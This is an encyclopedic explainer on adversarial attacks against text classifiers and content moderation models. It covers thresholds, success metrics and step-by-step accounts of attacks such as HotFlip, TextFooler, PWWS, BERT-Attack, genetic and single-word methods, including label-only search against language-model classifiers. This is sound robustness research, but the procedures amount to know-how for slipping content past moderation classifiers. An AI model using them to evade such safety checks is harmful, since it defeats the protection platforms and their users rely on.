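# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and the robustness of content moderation models

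## What is an adversarial attack on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to a class, such as toxic or benign, positive or negative, or spam or legitimate mail. An adversarial attack deliberately rewords a text so that the model assigns it to a different class, while a human reader would still put it in the original one. The reworded text is called an adversarial example, and the change, whether to characters, words or whole sentences, is called a perturbation. Many experiments use film reviews, where a wrong label does little harm. The practical concern is moderation models, the text classifiers that platforms use to decide which user content to block, demote or send to human review, because people whose posts are flagged have a reason to reword them and try again.

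### From text to verdict

Many classifiers in this research build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Before BERT can process a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. For each word, the tokeniser takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, until nothing is left (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, 2020). *Prioritizing Speech Test Cases* (2023) gives the example of "chattering", which becomes "chatter" and "ing". Splitting words this way lets a model cope with words outside its vocabulary, which include intentionally misspelled abuse, according to *HABERTOR* (2020), a paper that presents a hate-speech detector. But a wrong letter near the start of a word can prevent the long match, and the tokeniser then splits the word into short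 fragments that may rarely have appeared together in the model's training data.

The model turns the tokens into vectors, updates each vector with information from its neighbours, and outputs one raw number z per class, called the logit. The softmax function, which *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019) applies to film reviews, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one: p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example. Its target model, the model under attack, classified "the acting is amateurish" as negative with 63.7% confidence, so the negative logit was 0.56 higher than the positive one. With the "m" missing ("aateurish"), the same model classified the sentence as positive with 91.2% confidence, a lead of 2.34 for the positive logit, although no reader would take the typo for praise.

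Moderation models usually output one score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which runs seven classifiers over online comments, uses 0.6 for the open model Detoxify and 0.5 for another. For Perspective, a free toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) calls 0.5 a common choice and repeats its experiments at a stricter 0.8. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Perspective score does not correspond to severity, prevalence or the share of annotators who would object, and that researchers mostly chose their thresholds study by study. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the threshold, because a perturbation that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.6 gets the text past a threshold of 0.8 but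 not one of 0.5.

### What happens after the verdict

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, describes three ways to use a score. A human moderator can use it as a guide in deciding each case. The software can decide the clear cases and pass only those near the threshold to a moderator. Or an operator with few resources can have the software delete comments automatically based on the threshold. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for the comment software Talk, describes a mixed design. A commenter whose text scores above 0.8 gets a warning and a chance to revise. Talk publishes the new version if it scores below the threshold, and otherwise withholds it and adds it to a moderator's queue with the score attached.

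Classifiers are only one source of the items in human review queues. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) reports that volunteer moderators on Reddit review items reported by users and items that match patterns set in AutoModerator, a rule-based tool. Meta's system has the same basic parts but uses more automation. In 2023, Meta's *How technology detects violations* described a system that removed most violating posts automatically and sent others to review teams. Meta orders the reviewers' work by severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, announces a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer systems consistently outperform the existing ones in its tests. Users can still report posts and appeal, and people still make the final decision on appeals over disabled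 accounts.

A post that fools the classifier may still be caught, since any reader can report it. But a report comes only after somebody has seen the post, and if a classifier estimates how likely a post is to break the rules, an attack that lowers this estimate may also move the post down the reviewers' queue.

Moderation also goes wrong without attackers, so an attack has to be measured against a model's ordinary mistakes. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures, and platforms reversed 30% of them. That figure covers only appealed decisions, made by both people and machines, so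 it is weak evidence of the overall error rate of classifiers.

### The formal definition

Write f(x) for the model's verdict on a text x, y(x) for the correct label, and A(x) for the set of alterations that the rules of the experiment allow. Then x' is an adversarial example for x if four conditions hold:

- f(x) = y(x): the model was right about the original;
- f(x') ≠ f(x): the verdict has changed;
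- y(x') = y(x): the correct label has not;
- x' ∈ A(x): the alteration stays within the rules.

Papers differ in how strictly they require each condition. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, require a correct verdict on the original, because someone whose post already passes has no reason to alter it. Asthana and colleagues state only the changed verdict as a condition and treat the unchanged label as an ideal. Their data show why the label condition matters. One automatic attack turned the review above into "the acting is enthusiastic", which is positive, so the model was right to switch its verdict.

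The experimenter chooses the allowed set A(x). It may limit the share of words that an attack can change, or require the altered text to stay above a fixed level of similarity to the original. A looser set makes attacks easier, so success rates from studies with different sets are not directly comparable. The experimenter also chooses which kind of misclassification the attack tries to cause. In their work on toxic comments, Asthana and colleagues attacked only texts that the model had correctly classified as toxic. They thought the reverse attack, which gets a harmless text classified as toxic, was less common, though someone might trick another user into posting a text that triggers the filter.

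The idea came from image recognition, where it is easier to carry out. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, explain why the method does not carry over directly to text. Text is discrete, so a small step away from the vector for "dull" usually lands on no word at all. Readers can also see a swapped letter, and a swapped word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Attackers must instead search among whole substitutions, and the number of combinations grows quickly, so attack algorithms are mostly methods for choosing which ones to try. A twenty-word review with ten candidate replacements for each word has 11^20 versions, about 7 × 10^20, while Asthana and colleagues allowed each attack 500 tries per text.

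An accidental typo may also flip a classifier's verdict, but an attacker chooses changes for that purpose. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) found that Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes in toxic words but failed on changes they had selected by trial and error. Good performance on ordinary misspellings is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

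Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the examples or labels a model learns from. The model then misclassifies texts that nobody has altered. Hosseini and colleagues raised this as a risk for Perspective because its website invited users to submit corrections to scores, but they did not test it. Prompts that make a chatbot misbehave are also a separate subject, because they target what a model writes rather than how it classifies a text.

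### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of the input would change the score. The attacker can then rank every word by its influence on the score with a single gradient calculation. White-box access is realistic when an operator runs a model that anyone can download.

An attacker with black-box access sees only the classifier's outputs, which may be scores or just labels. Each text the attacker submits is a query. If removing one word from a review lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.84 and removing a different word lowers it to 0.62, an attacker who sees scores knows to concentrate on the second word. An attacker who sees only labels learns much less from each query, because most small edits don't change the label and the attacker can't tell whether they helped. Talk's warning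 is an example of label-only feedback, because the commenter learns that the text was over the threshold but not by how much.

Some attackers get no output from the target model, or cannot test drafts on it without drawing attention. They can still build an attack on a surrogate model that they control, then try it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because different models share some of their weaknesses.

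The terms in the literature are coarser than these distinctions. Zhang and colleagues divide attacks into white-box and black-box and do not separate scores from labels. Asthana and colleagues add a grey-box category for attacks that assume partial information. Of their twelve methods, two needed full access, five needed some information and five needed only the outputs. When a black-box attack is said to have succeeded, readers should check whether the attacker saw scores, since ordinary platform users usually do not.

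### Counting successes

Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 toxic posts. An attacker rewrites those 90, and 45 of them get through. The result can be reported in several ways, such as a 50% success rate for the attack or a fall in the model's detection rate from 90% to 45%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts caught before the attack | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Attack success rate, out of posts the model had caught | 45 / 90 | 50% |
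| Verdicts flipped, out of all toxic posts | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Toxic posts that now pass | (10 + 45) / 100 | 55% |
| Accuracy under attack | 45 / 100 | 45% |

The 50% is the attack's success rate, while the 55% is the error rate that users of the platform would see, including ten posts that the model misclassified without any attack. Studies use both denominators, often under similar names. Chai and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of altered texts that the model gets wrong, but note that accuracy under attack is calculated on a combined set of the altered texts and the originals that the model had already misclassified.

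When an attack targets every text the model classified correctly, its success rate is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after the attack to accuracy before it. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the success rate is 1 − 45/90, or 50%. Chai and colleagues cite a 2024 character-level attack by Aggarwal and Vishwakarma that cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. If that attack also targeted every correctly classified text, it flipped about 86% of the correct verdicts.

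Accuracy also depends on what else is in the test set. If the example also included 900 benign posts that nobody attacks and the model classifies correctly, the attack would lower accuracy only from 99% to 94.5%, even though the same 55 toxic posts would get through.

The query count is the number of times an attack submits text to the classifier. A paper that reports an average should state whether it covers all attempts or only the successful ones. If the 45 successes took 60 queries each and the 45 failures ran to a limit of 500, the average is 60 over successes and 280 over all attempts. An attack that needs hundreds of submissions per post may be easy to run against a model on the attacker's own computer but conspicuous on a platform that watches for repeated near-identical drafts.

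### From spam filters to Perspective

Adversarial attacks on text classifiers are older than the current models. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a message so that another filter would let it through. The same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described how spammers could defeat linear filters, which add up a weight for each word, by inserting "good words" typical of legitimate mail.

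Jigsaw opened a public demonstration page for its toxicity detector, Perspective, on 23 February 2017, according to the University of Washington. Hosseini and colleagues at the university demonstrated an early attack on it the next day. They could see only its scores, not the model or its training data. They took nine toxic sample phrases from Perspective's website and misspelled the abusive words or broke them up with punctuation or spaces. The scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. Perspective also made the opposite error, as the scores stayed between 65% and 84% when the researchers negated the phrases so that they denied the insult.

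Hosseini and colleagues tested nine hand-picked phrases, so their results cannot establish a general success rate for attacks on Perspective. The results do show that the weakness was easy to find, because the researchers varied the kinds of error for illustration and did not search for the most effective one. They suggested training on altered words, running a spell checker first, and temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail the threshold. They conceded that no training set could cover every variant of every word.

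The specific result no longer holds. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) resubmitted the altered phrases and found that Perspective gave them high toxicity scores. It is difficult to establish which change to the model was responsible, because Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers or a changelog, as Hartmann and colleagues document. Outsiders can test it again only until 31 December 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

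## How does an attack choose what to change?

Every automatic attack on a text classifier has to settle what counts as success, which edits to try, which of them to rule out, and in what order to test the rest. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, built a software toolkit around these four parts. Until then each published attack had its own code, and researchers often tested attacks on different texts and different target models, which made comparisons hard to trust. The toolkit names the parts as follows:

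- The goal function checks whether an attempt has succeeded. Usually any wrong class will do (an untargeted attack), but an attacker can also insist on one particular class (a targeted attack).
- The transformation produces candidate texts, for example by swapping a word for a synonym or by transposing two letters.
- The constraints reject candidates that stray too far from the original, such as those that turn a noun into a verb or alter more than a fixed share of the words.
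- The search method decides which candidates to submit to the target model and which to build on.

Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks from these parts. Seven of them appear below, and the goal of each is to make the classifier predict a wrong class. An embedding is the vector that represents a word inside a model. Sentence similarity compares two vectors that each represent a whole text.

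| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (word version) | Swap that the gradient favours | Similar embedding, same part of speech, cap on words changed | Beam search |
| TextFooler | Neighbour in a synonym embedding | Similar embedding, same part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| PWWS | Synonym from a dictionary | None beyond sparing stop words | Greedy, by weighted importance |
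| DeepWordBug | Misspelling | Cap on the number of character edits | Greedy, by word importance |
| TextBugger | Misspelling or neighbouring word | Sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| BERT-Attack | Word that BERT predicts in context | Sentence similarity, cap on words changed | Greedy, by word importance |
| Genetic attack | Neighbour in a synonym embedding | Similar embedding, fluency, cap on words changed | Genetic algorithm |

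New attacks often change one or two parts and reuse the rest from earlier work, so a higher success rate may come from a looser constraint rather than a better search.

### With access to gradients

An attacker with white-box access can estimate the effect of a swap without trying it. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) derived this estimate for characters and then adapted it to words. Let J = −log p(y | x) be the model's loss on a text x, where y is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows as the probability of the correct class falls, so the attacker wants to raise it.

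The token a at position i enters the model as an embedding e_a. Write g_i for the gradient of J with respect to that embedding. For a small step away from e_a, the loss changes by roughly the step multiplied by the gradient. If the attacker treats the jump from token a to token b as such a step, the estimated rise in the loss is

ΔJ ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g_i

Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same estimate in terms of one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Replacing a with b changes the vector by −1 at a's place and +1 at b's, so the estimate becomes the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. The two forms agree because the derivative for any token b equals e_b · g_i.

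Suppose a model gives a bad review a 0.94 probability of being negative, so the loss J is 0.06. For simplicity, embeddings here have two dimensions, though real ones have hundreds. The word "dull" is at (1.0, 0.2), where the gradient is (0.5, −1.0). Replacing it with "flat", at (0.8, −0.4), is a step of (−0.2, −0.6), so the estimated rise in loss is −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5. Replacing it with "tame", at (1.4, 0.3), gives an estimated rise of only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. "Flat" is therefore the better choice. If the estimate is right, it would raise the loss to 0.56 and lower the probability of "negative" to 0.57.

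One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Testing each swap separately in a 20-word review, with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, would take 600,000 queries. But the estimate is a straight-line extrapolation, and two words are seldom close enough together for it to be reliable, so it works best for shortlisting swaps.

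HotFlip uses beam search to make several changes. At each step, it computes the gradients for the current partial rewrites, extends them by one more swap, and keeps the b most promising results. A search for r swaps takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four topics. HotFlip could change at most 10% of the characters, yet it fooled the model on more than 90% of the attacked texts, even when they counted only errors made with at least 0.9 confidence.

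The word version of HotFlip did far worse. To preserve the meaning of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to be the same part of speech and to have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way). *OutFlip* (2021) states this as an optimisation problem in which the attack chooses the position and word with the largest estimated rise in loss, subject to those two conditions. With one or two swaps per review, HotFlip succeeded on only 41 texts, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly. The attack could use the gradient throughout, but very few replacement words met both conditions.

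### With access to scores only

A black-box attacker has no gradient, but can delete a word, submit what is left and see how far the score moves. The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It defines the importance of a word w_i as the drop in the probability of the correct class when the word goes:

I(w_i) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w_i)

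If the deletion alone changes the verdict, TextFooler adds the rise in the probability of the new class. In a two-class task this simply doubles the score. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Submit the original text and record the probability of the correct class.
2. Delete each word in turn, submit the remainder and calculate the word's importance.
3. Sort the words by importance and drop stop words such as "the" and "when".
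4. For the top word, collect up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in an embedding built for finding synonyms. Discard those with a different part of speech and those that push the sentence similarity below a set level.
5. Submit the text with each remaining candidate in place. If any of them changes the verdict, return the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the probability most and go on to the next word.

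Suppose a model gives the review "a slow and clumsy film with a dull script" a 0.94 probability of being negative. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | P(negative) for the remainder | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| clumsy | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| dull | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| slow | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| script | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| a, and, with, a | 0.94 each | 0.00 |

The search starts with "clumsy". Suppose four candidates meet the constraints: "awkward" gives 0.83, "gauche" 0.72, "ungainly" 0.66 and "inelegant" 0.58. None falls below 0.5, so TextFooler keeps "inelegant", the lowest-scoring option, and moves on to "dull". For that word, "boring" gives 0.61, "dreary" 0.55, "drab" 0.47 and "lacklustre" 0.41. Both "drab" and "lacklustre" change the verdict. If "drab" keeps the sentence closer to the original than "lacklustre" does, TextFooler returns "a slow and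 inelegant film with a drab script". The model classifies this sentence as positive, although readers would still consider it negative.

The attack used one query for the original, nine for the deletions and eight for the candidates, 18 in all. It used more than half of them to decide where to start. In general, an attacker needs n + 1 queries for a text of n words before changing anything. A review of 215 words, the average in the IMDB collection of film reviews, takes 216 queries at this stage, many of them for words like "the" that the search will then skip.

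Trying every combination would still take far more queries, because even this short review has 3,125 versions with four candidates for each of its five content words. The ranking also makes the attack more effective. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler against BERT choosing words in random order, while holding the share of changed words constant. On MR, a set of short film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when TextFooler used the ranking.

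The greedy search never revises the order in which it tries words. It scores each word once, by deleting it from the intact text. But deleting a word can have little effect even when replacing it with a particular substitute would have a large one. Suppose that changing "slow" to "unhurried" would by itself bring the probability down to 0.48. TextFooler never tries this substitution, because "slow" ranks third and the attack ends at the second word.

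### Variations on the greedy search

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, would find "unhurried". Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, test the substitutes first and settle the order afterwards. For each word, PWWS takes the synonyms in WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and finds the one that lowers the probability of the correct class most. Call that drop ΔP_i. (For a name, it also considers another name of the same type, such as a different place.) PWWS then measures the word's saliency S_i, the drop when an "unknown" token replaces the word, and ranks the words by

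H(w_i) = [exp(S_i) / Σ_k exp(S_k)] × ΔP_i

If the importance scores in the table serve as saliencies in the example, the weights in square brackets are 0.132 for "clumsy" and 0.112 for "slow". The largest drops are 0.36 for "clumsy" (from 0.94 to 0.58) and 0.46 for "slow" (from 0.94 to 0.48). "Slow" therefore scores 0.051 and "clumsy" 0.048. If no other word scores higher, PWWS changes "slow" first and is done after one word. However, it has to test every synonym of every word, which takes 30 queries instead of 18 when each of the five content words has four candidates.

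The saliency weighting affects the ranking less than the formula suggests. Each S_i is the same starting probability minus a number between 0 and 1, so no two saliencies can differ by more than 1, and no weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another. The ranking depends mostly on the effect of each substitute, which seems to reduce how much of the text has to change. Against a convolutional network, an older type of neural network, on IMDB reviews, ranking by saliency alone changed 14.4% of the words and left 9.6% accuracy, while PWWS changed 3.8% and left 5.5%. With a recurrent network, which reads a text in sequence, the reduction was much smaller, from 4.7% of the words to 3.4%.

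DeepWordBug, described in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), also ranks words, but it misspells the highest-ranked ones instead of replacing them with synonyms. It swaps two characters, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one. In one example, "this film has a special place in my heart" ends with "herat". The target models had fixed dictionaries and gave every word outside them the same "unknown" vector, so one typo could erase a word's contribution. BERT instead splits an unfamiliar word into fragments.

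Gao and colleagues also offer four ways to score a word. One replaces the word with "unknown". Another, the temporal head score, is the model's output on the text up to and including the word minus its output on the text before the word. The temporal tail score is the output on the text from the word to the end minus the output on the text after the word. The combined score adds the head score to a weighted tail score. Head and tail scores suit recurrent networks. Averaged over eight datasets, the attack cut accuracy by 68% for a word-level recurrent model and by 48% for a character-level convolutional model.

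*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of queries needed to score long texts. It first submits each sentence on its own and discards those whose label differs from that of the whole text. It then scores the words within the remaining sentences, starting with the sentence that the model classifies most confidently. For a review of ten sentences with 20 words each, the attacker can begin editing after about 30 queries, compared with 201 for TextFooler. This presumably works less well on a review whose tone depends on how its sentences combine, as in irony.

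For each important word, TextBugger, an attack by Li, Ji and colleagues, generates up to five versions: one with a space inserted, one missing a letter, one with two letters swapped, one with a look-alike or neighbouring character, and one that substitutes a related word. It tries them all and keeps the one that lowers the score most. With white-box access, it ranks words by gradient instead of using scoring queries.

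*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its substitutes from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, instead of from a synonym list. A synonym list ignores context, so it may include "testify" as a substitute for "show" in "show the money". The attack ranks words by how much the logit of the correct class falls when a blank replaces each word. It then runs BERT once over the original text and takes the most probable words at each position as candidates.

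BERT-Attack leaves the target word visible when it uses BERT to generate replacements, because with the word masked, BERT could predict "dog" as readily as "cat" after "I like the". Words that fit a context can also be opposites, so the attack filters out antonyms in sentiment tasks. If BERT's tokeniser has split the target word into pieces, the attack combines the predictions for the pieces and ranks the combinations by how probable they are under BERT.

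### Populations and paraphrases

A greedy search builds on one text at a time, while the genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) keeps 60 texts at once. It starts by making 60 copies of the original and changing one word in each. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms. It then narrows the replacements to the four that a language model rates most fluent in context and chooses the one that helps the attack most.

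In each generation, the attack checks whether the best altered copy of the text fools the target model. If it doesn't, the attack carries that copy into the next generation and fills the other 59 places with children. It draws two parents for each child at random, favoring the copies that come closest to fooling the model. It then takes each of the child's words at random from one parent or the other and makes one more change.

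If one parent reads "a slow and inelegant film with a dull script" and the other reads "a slow and clumsy film with a drab script", a child may inherit both "inelegant" and "drab", combining two edits that the search found separately. It may also inherit neither, in which case the offspring of fitter parents will displace it.

This attack needs many queries. With 60 members, four candidates per change and up to 20 generations, a full run submits about 5,000 texts, even without repeats. Morris and colleagues found that storing earlier results made the attack five times faster, because populations produce the same texts repeatedly.

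Alzantot and colleagues used a population-based search to fool a recurrent network on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version reached 52%, but it chose words at random instead of ranking them by importance, so the comparison overstates the advantage of a population-based search. TextFooler, a greedy attack that does rank words, later reached 99.7% against a recurrent network on IMDB with 5.1% of the words changed. The test conditions differed (Alzantot and colleagues cut reviews to 100 words), but the result gives no reason to think that a population-based search beats a well-ordered greedy one.

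All of these methods keep the sentence's structure. A paraphrase attack changes it, so the review might become "With its dull script, this film is slow and clumsy". The attacker can simply submit one rewrite after another until the verdict changes. Each rewrite takes one query, however long the text is, and no scoring is needed beforehand. But a limit on the share of altered words is little use when most of the words have moved, so the attacker relies entirely on a check that the whole sentence still means the same thing.

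Alzantot and colleagues list three approaches from 2018 to rewriting text: translating it into another language and back, applying machine-derived rewriting rules, and searching a space of sentence meanings. None of the 16 attacks in the first version of TextAttack rewrites whole sentences. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan, 2019) combines paraphrase with character edits in an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The stated reason is that DeepWordBug could do little but misspell words, and too many misspellings may destroy the meaning.

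### Results up to 2020

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of five collections. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracy figures and cover only texts that BERT had classified correctly.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
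| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

These figures and most of the target models are now dated. The results were surprising at the time because BERT was new and seemed robust. It did hold up better than its predecessors. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced a convolutional network's accuracy to 0.0% and a recurrent network's to 0.3%. On the fake news task, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a model call a real article fake, but much harder to make it call a fake article real, which is what a propagandist would want. The overall fake news figure hides this difference.

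When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check, BERT's accuracy on the MR reviews fell further, to 6.2%, and the attack needed 131 queries instead of 166. The choice of transformation probably matters even more than constraints like this one. On AG's News, PWWS reduced a convolutional network's accuracy to 56.7%, while TextFooler reduced another's to 1.5% with a similar share of changed words. The networks and samples differed, but TextFooler's 50 embedding neighbours give it many more words to try than PWWS gets from a dictionary of synonyms.

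Li, Ma and colleagues compared three attacks on BERT models. On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries per review, TextFooler to 13.6% with 1,134, and the genetic attack, tested on only 50 reviews, to 45.7% with 6,493. BERT-Attack's main advantage is that it needs fewer queries. Scoring the words of an average IMDB review to rank them takes about 216 queries, which is a fifth of TextFooler's total but nearly half of BERT-Attack's. With good substitutes, an attack needs fewer queries to find a replacement that works, so ranking accounts for a larger share of the total.

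### Changing a single word

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) examined the changes made by earlier attacks. Against a BERT classifier of film reviews, 49% of TextFooler's successes involved a single-word change, as did 66% of successes by CLARE, a later attack. The same words also recurred. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news. If some words disrupt a classifier in almost any text, an attacker can find them once and reuse them without ranking the words of each new text.

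Xu and colleagues define the flip capability κ(w) of a word w as the share of correctly classified texts in which replacing one word with w can change the model's classification. A model's robustness to single-word changes, ρ, is 1 minus the average of κ over the whole vocabulary. They computed κ by brute force for BERT on film reviews, which took 115 hours on one graphics processor. The average word could flip about 16% of the reviews, and the most disruptive 0.1% of words could flip up to 49%.

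Those numbers overstate the weakness, because κ also counts swaps that really change the meaning, such as putting "awful" into a favourable review.

SP-Attack, which Xu and colleagues build on κ, adds constraints. It estimates κ with HotFlip's gradient formula, but first masks the word at each position and takes the gradient there. This requires one pass per position but came closer to the brute-force values than using the intact sentence. SP-Attack then tries the 50 most disruptive words at different positions in a text, collects up to 50 versions that change the classifier's label, and returns the one with the best balance of similarity and fluency.

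An attack counted as successful if it fooled BERT while keeping the sentence similarity between the original and altered text above 0.8. SP-Attack succeeded on 93.5% of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly, compared with 90.0% for CLARE and 72.4% for TextFooler. On news topics, SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% and CLARE on 84.4%. Human annotators thought that 93% of the altered film reviews they saw had kept their original label.

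HotFlip's word version succeeded on 2% of reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, another set of short film reviews, while SP-Attack succeeded on 82% of reviews from the same source. The target models differed, but most of the gap probably comes from the attacks' different rules. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to resemble the one it replaced, whereas Xu and colleagues required only that the whole sentence stay similar, which is possible by their measure even when one word changes completely.

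Finding the disruptive words requires the classifier's gradients, so the preparation is white-box even though the attack itself needs only the classifier's outputs. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could work out the list and leak it. Although SP-Attack changes only one word, it can take many queries as they configured it. A 32-word review has 1,600 candidate texts, and the attack continues until it has found 50 that work or has tried them all. An attacker who needs only one success could stop much sooner.

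### Language models as targets

Researchers have recently tested whether the same methods defeat classifiers built on large language models, and how efficiently. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) attacked six models, including GPT-2, T5 and Llama 3, using WordNet synonyms and several ways of finding the important words. The standard greedy ranking deletes every word in turn. BinarySelect, a method from earlier in 2025, removes half the text at a time and continues with the half whose removal lowers the score more, until one word is left. Belde and colleagues' sentence-level hybrid finds the most influential sentence first and then deletes words one by one inside it, much as TextBugger does.

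In a 200-word text, BinarySelect can find the first word to change with about 16 queries, compared with 200 for greedy ranking. But it has to search again for each additional word, while one round of greedy scoring ranks them all. This probably explains why BinarySelect used more queries in total on IMDB. The table gives the success rate among correctly classified reviews and, after the comma, the average number of queries per successful attack. The hybrid is the version that splits long segments in three.

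| Target model | Greedy ranking | BinarySelect | Sentence-level hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99%, 425 | 98%, 484 | 98%, 362 |
| DeBERTa | 70%, 303 | 71%, 372 | 71%, 302 |
| GPT-2 | 90%, 593 | 90%, 652 | 98%, 443 |
| GPT-Neo | 98%, 462 | 98%, 583 | 98%, 445 |
| T5 | 99%, 412 | 98%, 480 | 98%, 368 |
| Llama 3 | 98%, 430 | 98%, 547 | 97%, 454 |

Belde and colleagues first report that the hybrid uses about a quarter fewer queries than BinarySelect. Compared with plain greedy ranking, it uses 15% fewer queries on DistilBERT and 25% fewer on GPT-2, but no fewer on DeBERTa and slightly more on Llama 3.

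A 2019-style synonym attack fooled Llama 3 about as often as it fooled DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. DeBERTa, a BERT-type model rather than a text generator, resisted best, but it had no advantage on Yelp reviews, where the greedy attack succeeded 95% of the time. Belde and colleagues made success easier by letting the attack change as many words as it needed and setting no minimum similarity, though successful attacks on Llama 3 changed only around a tenth of the words.

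They also relied on the target returning a probability with every verdict. An attacker who sees only labels can't compute importance scores this way, so one common approach is to replace many words at once until the label changes, then restore the original words one at a time, undoing any restoration that brings the correct label back.

Suppose the attacker has replaced all five content words of the example review and the model now labels it "positive". Restoring "film", "script" and then "slow" keeps that label, but restoring either "dull" or "clumsy" after that brings back "negative". The attack therefore ends with two changed words, "drab" for "dull" and "inelegant" for "clumsy". If the attacker instead restores "clumsy" and "dull" before trying "slow", only "unhurried" remains, because that word can change the label by itself. Each query shows only whether the label is still "positive",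 so the number of words left changed depends on the order in which the attacker tries to restore them.

Several papers from 2026 address this problem, including *LBA* (2026), which covers attacks with few queries, and *OASIS* (2026). *PivotAttack* (2026) extends the tests to recent language models. It compares label-only attacks under a limited query budget on five classification datasets. Its targets include Gemma 3, which classifies from an instruction alone, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model tested both with and without training for the task.

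## Does the altered text still mean the same?

An attack succeeds only if it changes the classifier's output while the text's correct label stays the same, but attacks often change both. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification switched from positive to negative, but most readers would also judge the altered review negative. By contrast, in an example from the TextAttack paper by Morris and colleagues, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" flips a model's output without changing the opinion the review expresses.

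Some researchers call an altered text valid if the correct label stays the same, while others require the whole meaning to stay the same. A change can meet one standard and fail the other. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English. Replacing "script" with "score" in a negative review changes the complaint but leaves the review negative.

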